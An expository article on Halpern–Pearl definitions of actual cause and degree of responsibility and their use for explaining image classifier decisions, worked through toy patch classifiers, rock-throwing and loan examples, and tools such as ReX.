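# Halpern–Pearl causes and degrees of responsibility as explanations of neural network decisions

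## Classifier decisions, counterfactuals and causal models

Actual causality is the branch of causal theory that deals with single events that have already happened. "David's thirty years of smoking caused the cancer he got last year" is a claim about actual causality, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim about what philosophers call type causality. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a formal definition of an actual cause in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Hana Chockler and Halpern added a number, the degree of responsibility, in 2004. Since 2020, Chockler and others have used these ideas to explain why a neural network gave a particular label to a particular image, which is also a single past event.

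### One output of one network

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, and returns a label such as "ladybug" or "bus". Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, write f as a chain of layers, f(x) = f_N(… f_2(f_1(x)) …), where each layer works on the result of the layer before it. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the coefficients inside the layers. Anyone who has the coefficients can compute the label for any image, but a list of millions of coefficients doesn't give a reason for the label that a person could check.

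In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) ask, "Why did the neural network classify the input the way it did?" In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) call an answer to this question about a single input a local explanation, whereas a global explanation covers every image in a class. They also treat the network as a black box, sending in images and reading off the top label without looking at the coefficients. One reason is that the networks are often proprietary, especially in healthcare, and outsiders cannot inspect their internals.

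Such a method returns a set of pixels. For a photograph of a ladybug, Chockler and colleagues found that less than 1% of the image was enough to get the label "ladybug" with everything else masked (replaced by a stand-in value). For a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough. A human would probably not point to the tyre, but the answer can still be correct, because the question is what information the network used. A strange answer may also be the first sign that something is wrong with the network.

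### Equations, contexts and interventions

Halpern and Pearl describe a situation by listing variables and then writing equations that fix the value of one variable from the values of others. Their stock example is a forest fire. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1: L for lightning, MD for a match that an arsonist drops, and FF for the fire. If either source is enough to set the forest alight, the whole model fits on two lines:

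L = U₁, MD = U₂

FF = max(L, MD)

These are structural equations. The equals sign assigns the value of the right-hand side to the variable on the left, as in a programming language. So lightning produces a fire, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike. Halpern suggests that the asymmetry of cause and effect comes from reading the equations in this one direction.

U₁ and U₂ are outside ("exogenous") variables, which represent what the model takes as given, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind. L, MD and FF are inside ("endogenous") variables, and each has its own equation. Only inside variables can be causes or effects. A context is one setting of the outside variables. In the context U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1, lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops the match. The theory mostly covers models without loops, where no variable feeds back into itself.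 In such a model, solving the equations in order for a given context gives every variable exactly one value.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides its equation, with no need to explain how the variable came to have that value. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace MD = U₂ with MD = 0, keep the other equations and solve again. Lightning still has the value 1, so FF = max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest burns anyway. This is usually written [MD ← 0](FF = 1), meaning that FF is 1 when MD is set to 0. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both sources, the equation for FF becomes FF = min(L, MD), and the same intervention gives FF = 0, so the forest does not burn.

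*Causes and Explanations* defines causes using a model that already has causal relations in it. Halpern and Pearl argue that this is not circular, because the two kinds of causal knowledge differ. The model's equations hold general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, and the definition uses it to settle a question about one event, such as whether arson started a particular fire on a particular day. They accept that the verdict depends on the model. Two closely related models can lead to opposite verdicts, and a factor with no variable cannot be a cause. In Halpern's example, if the model leaves out smoking, then smoking does not count as a cause of Sam's lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence a strength because people then argue about which model describes the world better, which they think is the right thing to argue about.

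That argument may never end for forest fires and court cases, but it should be much shorter for a classifier, because the mechanism is available and anyone can run it again. The *Background information* page from the developers of ReX, the tool in the 2026 paper, assumes that one can intervene on a model's inputs and observe changes in its outputs, so there is no need to guess what the network would have done. The modeller still has to choose the variables and decide what it means for a piece of an image to be "absent", and both choices can affect the resulting explanation.

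### A classifier with four patches

Real images have too many pixels to check by hand, so this example uses a toy classifier whose input has four patches, A, B, C and D. It returns "bird" if C is visible or if A and B are both visible, and "not bird" otherwise. C could be the bird's head, A and B a wing and a foot that are convincing only together, and D a piece of sky.

Start with all four patches visible and hide one at a time:

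| Hidden patch | Still visible | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D | bird |
| A | B, C, D | bird |
| B | A, C, D | bird |
| C | A, B, D | bird |
| D | A, B, C | bird |

The label never changes, so this test implies that nothing in the image caused it. That can't be right, because hiding all four patches removes the bird label. The test also fails to distinguish C, which is enough on its own to produce the label, from D, which makes no difference to the label on any of the sixteen possible inputs.

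The table applies the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973, and courts use it to decide who caused an injury. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines X = x as a but-for cause of an outcome in a given context if X = x and the outcome both hold in that context, and there is some other value x′ such that the intervention X ← x′ makes the outcome false.

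When all the patches are visible, none of them is a but-for cause of the label "bird". If C is hidden from the start, A and B are both but-for causes, because hiding either one removes the label. But-for causes also depend on context in the forest fire example. If the lightning and the match are both present and either is enough to start the fire, neither is a but-for cause, but if the wood is wet and needs both, each is.

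The problem in the table is overdetermination, where several events are each enough to produce the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Here patch C is enough by itself, and so are A and B together. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so under the but-for test no one's vote caused the victory. If he had won 6–5, every vote for him would have been a cause.

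Photographs may well often contain more than one set of pixels that is enough for the classifier's label, because objects have redundant parts. In a photograph of a bus, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues found that the rear tyre was enough, and so was a second set made up of the front tyre and a very small piece of the rear one.

Preemption is a related difficulty. It occurs when one event causes the outcome and so prevents a backup from causing it, as when one fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire would have reached it.

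### Changing more than one thing

An obvious response to the table is to hide more patches. The classifier returns "not bird" when A and C are hidden together, and also when B and C are. Each of these altered images is a perturbation counterfactual, an input whose features have been altered directly so that the classifier gives it a different label. A family of explanation methods looks for such inputs, preferably with as few changes as possible. These methods can find them by search, without structural equations or a definition of cause.

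Some measures built on this idea still change one feature at a time. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, 2020) measure how necessary a feature's value is by letting only that feature change and counting how often the output flips. On the toy classifier, with all patches visible, every patch would score zero.

Their measure of sufficiency works the other way round and does better. It holds one feature at its original value, lets all the others vary and checks whether the output can still flip. With C held visible, the output never flips. With A held visible, it flips in two of the eight settings of the other patches, and with D held visible, in three of the eight. The measure therefore ranks C clearly first and A slightly above D. D's irrelevance becomes plain only when its rate is compared with the rate for no patch held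 at all, which is also three in eight.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) goes further by testing subsets of features, and aims to detect interactions between them. This is enough to find the pairs {A, C} and {B, C}. The empty table is therefore a good reason not to test patches one at a time, but it doesn't yet support the Halpern–Pearl definitions, since a plain search over subsets also finds the pairs.

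Halpern and Pearl address this by testing one candidate cause at a time while allowing a change elsewhere, which they call a contingency. The label does not depend on A as things stand, but it does under the contingency that C is hidden. It never depends on D, whatever else is visible. This test determines whether each patch is a cause, whereas a perturbation counterfactual produces only an altered image. However, the test needs rules about which contingencies are allowed. Without them, it would count the second fire as a cause of the house burning down, because the second fire would have burned it down if the first had never started.

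### From the 2001 definition to ReX

Most revisions of the definition have changed those rules. The 2001 version let the tester give other variables values other than their actual ones, subject to a restriction meant to protect the process that produced the outcome. In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which this version arguably gave the wrong answer, and Halpern and Pearl tightened the restriction in the 2005 journal version. More counterexamples followed. Adding variables to the model, or assumptions about what is normal, could deal with most of them, but Halpern did not always find these repairs satisfactory. His 2015 revision is simpler and stricter, and lets the tester hold other variables only at their actual values.

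All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition agree about but-for causes, so they can disagree only where the but-for test fails, which is where a further definition is needed. Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best he could hope to do was show that a definition is useful.

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern used the same framework to define degree of responsibility. They based it on the number of changes a contingency requires, which differs between the 11–0 election and the 6–5 one.

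Sun and colleagues extended this approach to images sixteen years later, when they presented a tool called DeepCover at a computer vision conference in 2020. DeepCover makes 2,000 randomly masked copies of an image, ranks the pixels with formulas that software engineers use to locate bugs, and adds pixels from the top of the ranking until the classifier gives the original label again. Its link to causality is fairly weak, because Sun and colleagues say they adopt Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation "loosely" and leave out the parts that refer to causal models.

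A year later, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) presented the first image tool to use causes and responsibility directly, in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They designed it for photographs in which something blocks part of the object, so that the evidence for the label lies in separate places. They assumed that the areas of an image are independent of one another, which makes the definition of a cause much shorter, and ranked areas by their responsibility for the label. In their list of papers, the ReX developers credit this work, published as *Explanations for Occluded Images*, with introducing causality to the explanation of image classifiers, though they count the DeepCover paper as the first on ReX.

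In 2024 Chockler and Halpern argued that Mothilal and colleagues, who had claimed to use Halpern's definition of explanation, had replaced one of its clauses with a stronger requirement. They also argued that the original definition could explain outputs such as "no tumour". The full account of ReX appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026. Its acknowledgements thank Halpern, who had discussed the core ideas with its authors and who died in February 2026.

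The image papers use different versions of the definition. Chockler, Kroening and Sun chose the 2005 version over Halpern's later one because they wanted causes to be single pixels. The 2024 and 2026 papers use the 2015 version, under which a cause may have to be a set. When all four patches of the toy classifier are visible, A is a cause of "bird" under the 2005 version but only part of a cause under the 2015 version.

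## Writing a classifier's decision as a causal model

The forest fire example needed only three variables, and they were fairly obvious. For a classifier, the modeller has to decide what the variables stand for, which values they can take, what counts as the outcome, and which context to start from. Each decision changes the question being asked and therefore affects the explanation, even though the network stays the same.

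### What the variables stand for

The finest-grained choice for an image is one variable per pixel, which the definitions by Chockler and Halpern and by Chockler and colleagues both use. The network receives pixels, so nobody has to decide beforehand where the bird's head ends. The number of pixels is a problem, though, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them and so 2^50,176 ways to choose which to hide.

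The toy classifier has only sixteen, because its variables are patches. But an answer can't be more precise than the patches. LIME, a popular tool that scores patches by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, gets its patches from a separate program and never refines them. Chockler and colleagues note that if the patches are too coarse, the explanation includes irrelevant pixels. On brain scans, the patches had no medical meaning, which hurt LIME's results. ReX also tests patches, but it cuts them at random, subdivides them and starts again with new cuts.

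For a table, the natural variables are the columns, as in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, which covers income and credit data. Unlike one pixel's brightness, a value such as "income = 40,000" makes sense to a person. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) lets the modeller declare some variables endogenous and leave the others exogenous, so not every column has to be treated as a possible cause. For example, someone who wants to know which changeable factors led to an applicant's refusal could leave age exogenous.

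The variables can also be human concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people have named, such as "red wing", and then computes the label from those scores. With the concepts as variables, one can ask whether the red wing caused the label, rather than which pixels did. Most image classifiers have no concept layer, but one can also use the units inside an ordinary network as variables.

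### Which values they can take

Chockler and Halpern let each pixel variable take any colour and intensity, which gives about 16.8 million values per pixel in an ordinary colour image. Every possible image is then a context, so one can ask what the network would do if a pixel were any other colour, or if the same cat's head appeared in a different photograph. Mothilal and colleagues do the same with table columns.

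Chockler and colleagues instead build a new model for each image, with a binary variable for each pixel. The value 1 means the pixel keeps its original colour, and 0 means a masking value replaces it. The model can therefore represent the effect of masking a pixel, but not of changing it to some other colour, such as green.

The range of allowed values matters because a variable passes the but-for test if *some* other value would remove the outcome. In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, covering the sky with grey would probably leave the label unchanged, but painting a large aeroplane there might well change it to "airliner". With full colour ranges, the sky would then count as a but-for cause of "bird", because the label depended on there being no aeroplane in it. Almost any large region could become a cause in this way. The binary mask avoids this by allowing only one alternative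 value, but the result is then relative to that value.

Someone therefore has to choose the alternative, and the choice can change the results. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) replaces the single masking value with a function that can give each pixel its own value. Another image can then serve as the mask, with the candidate explanation placed on top of it.

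### What counts as the outcome

The output variable O can be the label itself, as it is for Chockler and Halpern. In ReX, it records only whether the label has stayed the same:

O = 1 if N(v ⊙ x) = N(x), and O = 0 otherwise

Here N is the network, x is the original image, v is the mask and v ⊙ x is the masked image. O is enough to explain why the image got its label, but it doesn't record what the label changed to. Kelly and Chockler started with a small set of pixels that was enough for the label "ladybug". When they restored a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. Hiding a different set of pixels from the full photograph gave "leaf beetle". ReX's model has O = 0 in both cases, so explaining why the network chose "ladybug" rather than "leaf beetle" requires the label itself.

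The binary output also ignores confidence, the score the network gives its label. A ResNet50, a standard image classifier, labelled a photograph of a washbasin with confidence 0.6. A very small part of the photograph got the same label with confidence 0.04. O is 1 in both cases, although it seems hard to justify treating the two results as the same.

When a network returns only a number, the modeller has to say which numbers count as the same outcome. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes a network that estimates a borrower's risk of default. The bank's threshold is 0.5, so an applicant with a score of 0.66 is "high risk". One can ask why the score was at least 0.5 or why it was close to 0.66. The second question often has more causes, because smaller changes in the score count as a different outcome.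 Strobel and colleagues use the threshold in their worked example and closeness to the original score in their experiments.

### Which context to start from

With binary masks and a binary output, the toy classifier's decision about its four-patch image becomes:

A = U_A, B = U_B, C = U_C, D = U_D

O = max(C, min(A, B))

In the first line, the outside variables fix which patches are visible. The second line omits D because D never affects O. Chockler and colleagues describe this kind of model as having depth 2, since it has one layer of inputs and one layer for the output, and the equation for O represents the whole network. Nobody can write that equation in one line for a real network, but we can evaluate it by masking the image and running the network.

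The context can be the full image, u₁, in which every patch has the value 1, or the fully masked image, u₀, in which every patch has the value 0. Interventions on u₁ hide patches, while interventions on u₀ reveal them:

| Context | Intervention | Visible afterwards | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | hide C | A, B, D | 1 |
| u₁ | hide A and C | B, D | 0 |
| u₁ | hide B and C | A, D | 0 |
| u₀ | reveal A | A | 0 |
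| u₀ | reveal C | C | 1 |
| u₀ | reveal A and B | A, B | 1 |

Starting from the full image, the smallest sets of patches whose masking removes the label are {A, C} and {B, C}, the pairs already found. Starting from the masked image, the smallest sets whose restoration produces the label are {C} and {A, B}. The equations are the same in both cases.

ReX starts from the masked image. Chockler and colleagues prove that their explanations of a label correspond exactly to the causes, under the 2015 definition, of the blank image *not* getting that label. In the toy example, C being hidden is a cause of the blank image being labelled "not bird". This only works if the blank image gets a different label from the original. If the blank image were also labelled "bird", the smallest set of patches sufficient for that label would be empty.

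### Do pixels cause other pixels?

No patch in the toy model appears in another patch's equation. Chockler and Halpern call such variables causally independent, meaning that setting some of them leaves the rest unchanged. Formally, the variables in a set X are causally independent if, for every context, every strict subset Y of X, every choice of values y for Y and every variable Z in X but not in Y, Z = z holds exactly when [Y ← y](Z = z) holds.

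The toy classifier satisfies this because its rule treats each patch as an independent on/off input. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses the same two-layer model, with the variables of a logical formula as inputs, none of which depends on another. Independence is less clear in photographs, and the main authors in this field have given different answers about it.

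In an early preprint of their 2024 paper, Chockler and Halpern stated that there are no dependencies between the input variables. In the published version, they added that this is a non-trivial assumption and "in general, is not true in practice". For example, they wrote, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show a cat's eye. They kept the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to extract. Two years later, Chockler and colleagues argued that independence describes images accurately.

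They argue that a classifier works on data, not on the things the data represents. If some pixels caused others, covering the first would change the rest, but it doesn't. The "Photobombing" dataset, which the ReX researchers made by placing patches over ordinary photographs, shows that the result is still a valid input. They accept that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, because photographs usually show real objects. But masking only disrupts those correlations, and a correlation between two pixels doesn't mean that either one causes the other.

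This seems right for the image file, even when the image shows a cat. The ear pixels don't produce the eye pixels, because the cat produces both and painting over the ear doesn't change the eye. The argument is less convincing for the scene in front of the camera. Chockler and colleagues claim that putting a real object in front of the subject doesn't change the uncovered pixels either, but objects cast shadows and cameras adjust their exposure, so some of those pixels probably would change.

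Chockler and Halpern also describe two pixels coupled so that turning the first on turns the second off. They think there may well be causal connections between pixels in an image, say that no current approach seems to deal with them, and call for explanations that do. They don't give a realistic example, and it isn't clear what a photograph with such connections would look like. The ReX paper cites this 2024 paper for a fuller discussion of independence but doesn't mention that it reaches the opposite conclusion.

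The ReX paper makes an exception for concept bottleneck models and other models that are supposed to learn causes rather than correlations. It says that independence may fail for these models and that assuming it could give inaccurate results. This makes sense if the concepts describe the object. A bird without wings can't have red wings, so setting "has wings" to 0 while leaving "red wing" at 1 describes a bird that could not exist.

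### When the inputs describe a person

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for independence more generally. It distinguishes an object's true features from the values someone enters into the algorithm. One can change the entered values without assuming anything about how the true features affect one another. The argument applies to tabular data as well as images, since typing a new income into a loan form doesn't change the amount in the savings box.

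But a loan applicant can't get a higher income by typing. In Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, the philosopher Sander Beckers separates explanations of the model's behaviour from "action-guiding" explanations, which tell people what would happen if they did something. For action-guiding explanations, he writes, independence "rarely holds". His example is a loan system with these equations:

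savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

loan granted if income + 5 × savings > 225,000

An applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, so the initial deposit was 2,500. The total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is below 225,000, so the system refuses the loan. In the two-layer model, savings stay at 25,000 when income changes, so the applicant needs an income above 100,000. But a higher income also raises savings. In a model with an arrow from income to savings, the total becomes 2.5 × income + 12,500, which passes 225,000 once income is above 85,000.

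Beckers isn't satisfied with the second figure on its own either. An applicant who is told only "earn more than 85,000" may decide that savings don't matter and spend them, and the system will then refuse the loan again. He therefore wants the explanation to say that savings must continue to depend on income as before.

He also imagines that everyone with more than 1,000,000 in savings rents a safety deposit box. A network trained to predict who gets a loan might learn that a box is enough. The box could then be the correct explanation of why the network predicted a loan, but renting one would be absurd advice, because it doesn't increase anyone's savings. Mothilal and colleagues make a similar concession in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They assume independence for simplicity, but say that dependencies matter when telling people how to get a different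 decision.

Strobel and colleagues drop the assumption and compute causes for networks whose inputs depend on one another. They tested this on data from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. Ignoring the dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious. They judged which causes were spurious using equations they supplied, so the accuracy of that figure depends on the accuracy of the equations.

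Good equations are hard to write even for a small example. In their loan-risk model, high expenses without a high income normally lead to negative cashflow, and a background factor can reverse the result. Their applicant has a high income and negative cashflow, so the background factor must be on. If the applicant's income falls and expenses stay high, the rule predicts negative cashflow, but the same background factor reverses it, so earning less removes the cashflow problem. This is surely not the intended result, and a model that treated the features as independent would at least have left cashflow unchanged.

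The size of the model is also limited. The method of Strobel and colleagues finds every minimal cause within three minutes in models with up to 28 yes-or-no variables. That is useful for a table but far short of the 50,176 variables needed to represent each pixel of a 224 × 224 image. Part of the computing time comes from requiring a complete and exact list of causes.

Independence makes the problem easier partly because several causal notions become equivalent under it, as Beckers proves. In the loan example, it mattered whether savings stayed fixed or followed income, but without the savings equation both readings give 100,000. Halpern's 2015 definition relies mainly on holding some variables at their actual values while others change. This has no effect in a pixel model, because those variables would have kept their actual values anyway.

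Deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as models grow. Chockler and colleagues show that this is easier in their two-layer model, where one can test a single pixel by revealing it and running the network. For a set of pixels, one also has to check that no smaller part of the set would be enough, and that problem remains intractable.

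## Testing whether part of the input caused the output

The 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition each have three conditions, AC1, AC2 and AC3, and differ only in AC2. Below, X = x is the candidate cause, where X is one or more variables, and φ is the outcome, such as O = 1 for the label "bird".

AC1 requires X = x and φ to hold in the actual context. A hidden patch can't have caused the label by being visible.

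AC3 requires X to be minimal, so no smaller part of it may satisfy AC1 and AC2. In an example from Halpern, someone starts a fire by dropping a lit cigarette. Without AC3, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause of the fire. In the toy classifier, AC3 keeps D, the patch of sky, out of any set that satisfies AC1 and AC2 without it.

AC2 is a but-for test that the tester may run under a contingency. The tester picks some of the other variables, W, sets them to values w, and checks whether the outcome then depends on X. The versions differ in which values w the tester may choose and what else must hold afterwards.

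### The 2001 version

Halpern and Pearl split the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables that carry its effect to the outcome, which they call the "active causal process". W contains the rest. AC2 holds if, for some split, some values w and some new values x′ for X:

(a) [X ← x′, W ← w](not φ)

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

Here z* stands for the values that the Z variables have in the actual context. Part (a) means that changing X removes the outcome when W has its new values. Part (b) means that the outcome occurs when X is back at its actual value and W keeps its new values, even if the tester also puts any of the Z variables back to their actual values.

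Under part (a) alone, almost any part of the input would count as a cause. If we hide A and C and then also hide D, the output is "not bird", so D passes part (a) even though the classifier ignores D. D fails part (b) because, with A and C hidden, the output is "not bird" even when D is visible.

With all four patches visible in the original image, the test works out like this:

| Candidate | Contingency | Output with candidate hidden | Output with candidate visible |
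|---|---|---|---|
| A | hide C | not bird | bird |
| B | hide C | not bird | bird |
| C | hide A | not bird | bird |
| D | hide A and C | not bird | not bird |

A, B and C are therefore each a cause of "bird". D is not a cause, because it doesn't appear in the equation for O and so no contingency would make O depend on it. AC3 holds automatically for a single variable, and Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and separately Hopkins, proved that every cause under this version is a single variable.

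Halpern and Pearl considered letting the tester hold W only at its actual values, which would satisfy part (b) automatically. But they argued that some genuine causes can be found only by setting W to other values. In their example, two arsonists start a fire that either match alone would have started. Halpern adopted the restriction fourteen years later.

### The 2005 version

Now suppose someone covers patch B, the bird's foot, before the classifier receives the image. The context is A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, D = 1, and the output is max(1, min(1, 0)) = 1. The label is still "bird", but only because of C, the head, since A, a wing, has no effect without the foot.

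Under the 2001 version, A is still a cause. The tester chooses W = {B, C}, reveals B and hides C. Then:

- With A hidden, O = max(0, min(0, 1)) = 0, so part (a) holds.
- With A visible, O = max(0, min(1, 1)) = 1, so part (b) holds.

The tester made up an image with a foot and no head, in which the wing affects the output, and used it to count the wing as a cause in an image where the wing has no effect.

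Hopkins and Pearl found the same problem in 2003 with a story about a prisoner. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies. The equation for the death is (A and B) or C, which is the same as the toy classifier's rule. The 2001 version counts A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the death, even though B never fired it.

Halpern and Pearl responded by strengthening part (b):

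[X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now also occur if the tester makes only some of the changes to W and leaves the other W variables alone. For A, with B hidden in the input, the test goes as follows:

1. The label depends on A only when B is visible and C is hidden. So W has to contain both B and C, with B set to 1 and C set to 0.
2. Let W′ contain only C. The tester hides C and leaves B alone, so B keeps its actual value of 0.
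3. With A visible, O = max(0, min(1, 0)) = 0. The label has gone even though A has its actual value, so part (b) fails.

Step 1 leaves no other contingency to try, so A is not a cause. C is still a cause, because hiding it removes the label without any contingency.

A, B and C remain causes when all four patches are visible. Each successful contingency in the table hides just one patch, so the only extra case to check is the original image, where the tester hides nothing.

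Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that a cause can include more than one variable under the 2005 version of the definition. Halpern and Pearl had claimed that causes would still always be single variables.

### The 2015 version

The 2005 version also gives a counterintuitive answer in an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it is on whenever at least two switches are in the same position. Switch 1 is at 1, and switches 2 and 3 are both at −1. Intuitively, switch 1 has nothing to do with the lamp being on. But if the tester moves switch 2 to 1, the lamp stays on while switch 1 is at 1 and goes off if switch 1 moves to 0, because then no two switches match. Part (b) also holds, since moving switch 2 back to −1 makes it match switch 3 again. Switch 1 is therefore a cause under the 2005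 version. Images could presumably raise the same problem, since a pixel that can take any colour is like a switch with very many positions.

Halpern's 2015 revision removes such contingencies. AC2 now requires a set W, with actual values w, and new values x′ for X such that:

[X ← x′, W ← w](not φ)

The tester may only hold W at its actual values. Part (b) is no longer needed, because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing, and AC1 already requires the outcome to hold in the actual situation.

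Switch 1 is no longer a cause of the lamp being on, but switches 2 and 3 still are. When B is hidden in the toy image, the tester can only hold B at 0 and C at 1, so hiding A has no effect, and C is the only cause.

With all four patches visible, no single patch passes the test, so the tester has to try sets of patches. The pairs found earlier, {A, C} and {B, C}, both pass and are causes. Hiding A and B fails because C remains visible. The set {A, B, C} violates AC3 because it contains a smaller set that passes.

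| Image | 2001 causes | 2005 causes | 2015 causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| all patches visible | A, B, C separately | A, B, C separately | {A, C} and {B, C} |
| B hidden | A, C separately | C | C |

{A, C} is a cause because both the wing and the head have to change before the label does. This doesn't mean the classifier needed them together, since the head was enough by itself.

Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause" and suggests that these parts often match what people ordinarily call causes. He proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions, but the reverse doesn't hold, as switch 1 shows.

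Halpern's 2015 version also separates two cases that the earlier versions treat alike. If a forest fire needs both lightning and a match, each is a cause by itself under all three versions. If either is enough, the earlier versions count each as a cause, but the 2015 version counts only the pair. Halpern thinks both answers have some merit.

### Suzy and Billy

The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

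A model with only the two throws can't express this. If the bottle shatters whenever either of them throws, their roles are symmetric, as with the lightning and the match. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits:

SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws)

BH = BT and not SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers hasn't hit)

BS = SH or BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

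ST and BT record the throws, and both are 1. These are the cases that matter under the 2015 version:

| Intervention | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so the tester may hold BH at 0, and then the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. This scenario is strange because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and still doesn't hit it. Halpern justifies using it by arguing that when we say Suzy broke the bottle, we point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit and his didn't.

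Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits no matter what he does, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. It isn't part of a cause either, since any set containing both throws contains a smaller cause, Suzy's throw (ST).

The earlier versions give the same answers with a different test. For Suzy, the tester sets BT to 0, and the bottle then shatters only if she throws. For Billy, the tester sets ST to 0, which satisfies part (a). But part (b) also lets the tester set BH back to its actual value of 0, and then the bottle doesn't shatter even though Billy throws. Other contingencies fail for the same reason. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH, and BH depends on his throw only when SH is 0, so setting BH back to 0 always keeps the bottle from shattering.

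Halpern also considers a shorter model in which BS is 1 if Suzy's rock shatters the bottle and 2 if Billy's does. It gives the right answer too, but he thinks it "borders on cheating", because the modeller has to know the cause to write the equation.

The same need for extra variables comes up in hardware verification, where engineers check a design against a formal specification. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a system in which every request must eventually receive a grant. In its example, one request is followed by three grants. Each grant is a cause of the system meeting its specification, under the contingency that the other two are missing. An engineer who thinks only the first grant matters has to add variables for the order of the grants.

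### Two coupled pixels

Chockler and Halpern describe two coupled pixels whose equations are the same as those of the rock-throwing story. Each pixel has its own power supply, but the first pixel, when on, switches the second off. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. The power supplies correspond to the throws and the pixels to the hits.

Suppose both supplies are on, so the first pixel is lit, the second is dark, and the label is "active". Cutting the power to the first pixel lights the second, so the label stays the same and the but-for test identifies no cause. If we hold the second pixel dark, as it actually was, cutting the power to the first pixel changes the label. The first supply is therefore a cause and the second is not.

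Chockler and Halpern expect existing explanation tools to return the first pixel here, because these tools ignore dependencies between pixels. That answer would be right, because masking the first pixel in the image file leaves the second pixel's stored value unchanged. This in effect holds the second pixel at its actual value, as the 2015 version allows. But the tools can't answer questions about the power supplies, which are not in the file, so someone who wanted to change the label by flipping a power switch would need the full model.

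### When the inputs are independent

The Suzy and Billy example needed a contingency because BH would have changed when ST did. In the two-layer pixel model, no pixel changes unless the tester changes it, so the 2015 definition becomes much simpler.

Let O = g(V₁, …, Vₙ) be the output for inputs V₁, …, Vₙ. Suppose the inputs are causally independent and no other endogenous variables lie between them and the output. Then X = x is a cause of O = o exactly when X is a minimal flipping set, meaning that some change to the inputs in X alters the output while all other inputs stay as they are, and changing only a proper subset of X never does.

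To prove it, suppose first that X = x satisfies AC2, with new values x′ and some set W held at its actual values w.

1. W can't contain O, because holding O at o would keep the outcome in place. So W contains only inputs.
2. Because the inputs are independent, setting X to x′ leaves every other input at its actual value, including those in W.
3. Setting W to w therefore gives those inputs the values they already have. The function g receives the same inputs with or without this step and returns the same output.
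4. So setting X to x′ changes the output by itself, with W empty.

Conversely, if setting X to x′ changes the output by itself, AC2 holds with W empty. So for independent inputs AC2 is just the but-for test applied to the whole set X, and AC3 adds that no smaller set passes it. ∎

Chockler and Halpern use this step in their 2024 paper, and Chockler and colleagues use it for ReX. The step also means that, in such a model, one can find every cause by changing inputs and checking whether the label changes, which matters when judging what the definition adds.

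A flipping set is minimal if it contains no smaller flipping set, even if other flipping sets in the input have fewer pixels. A photograph could have one minimal flipping set of 50 pixels and another of 5,000, and both would be causes.

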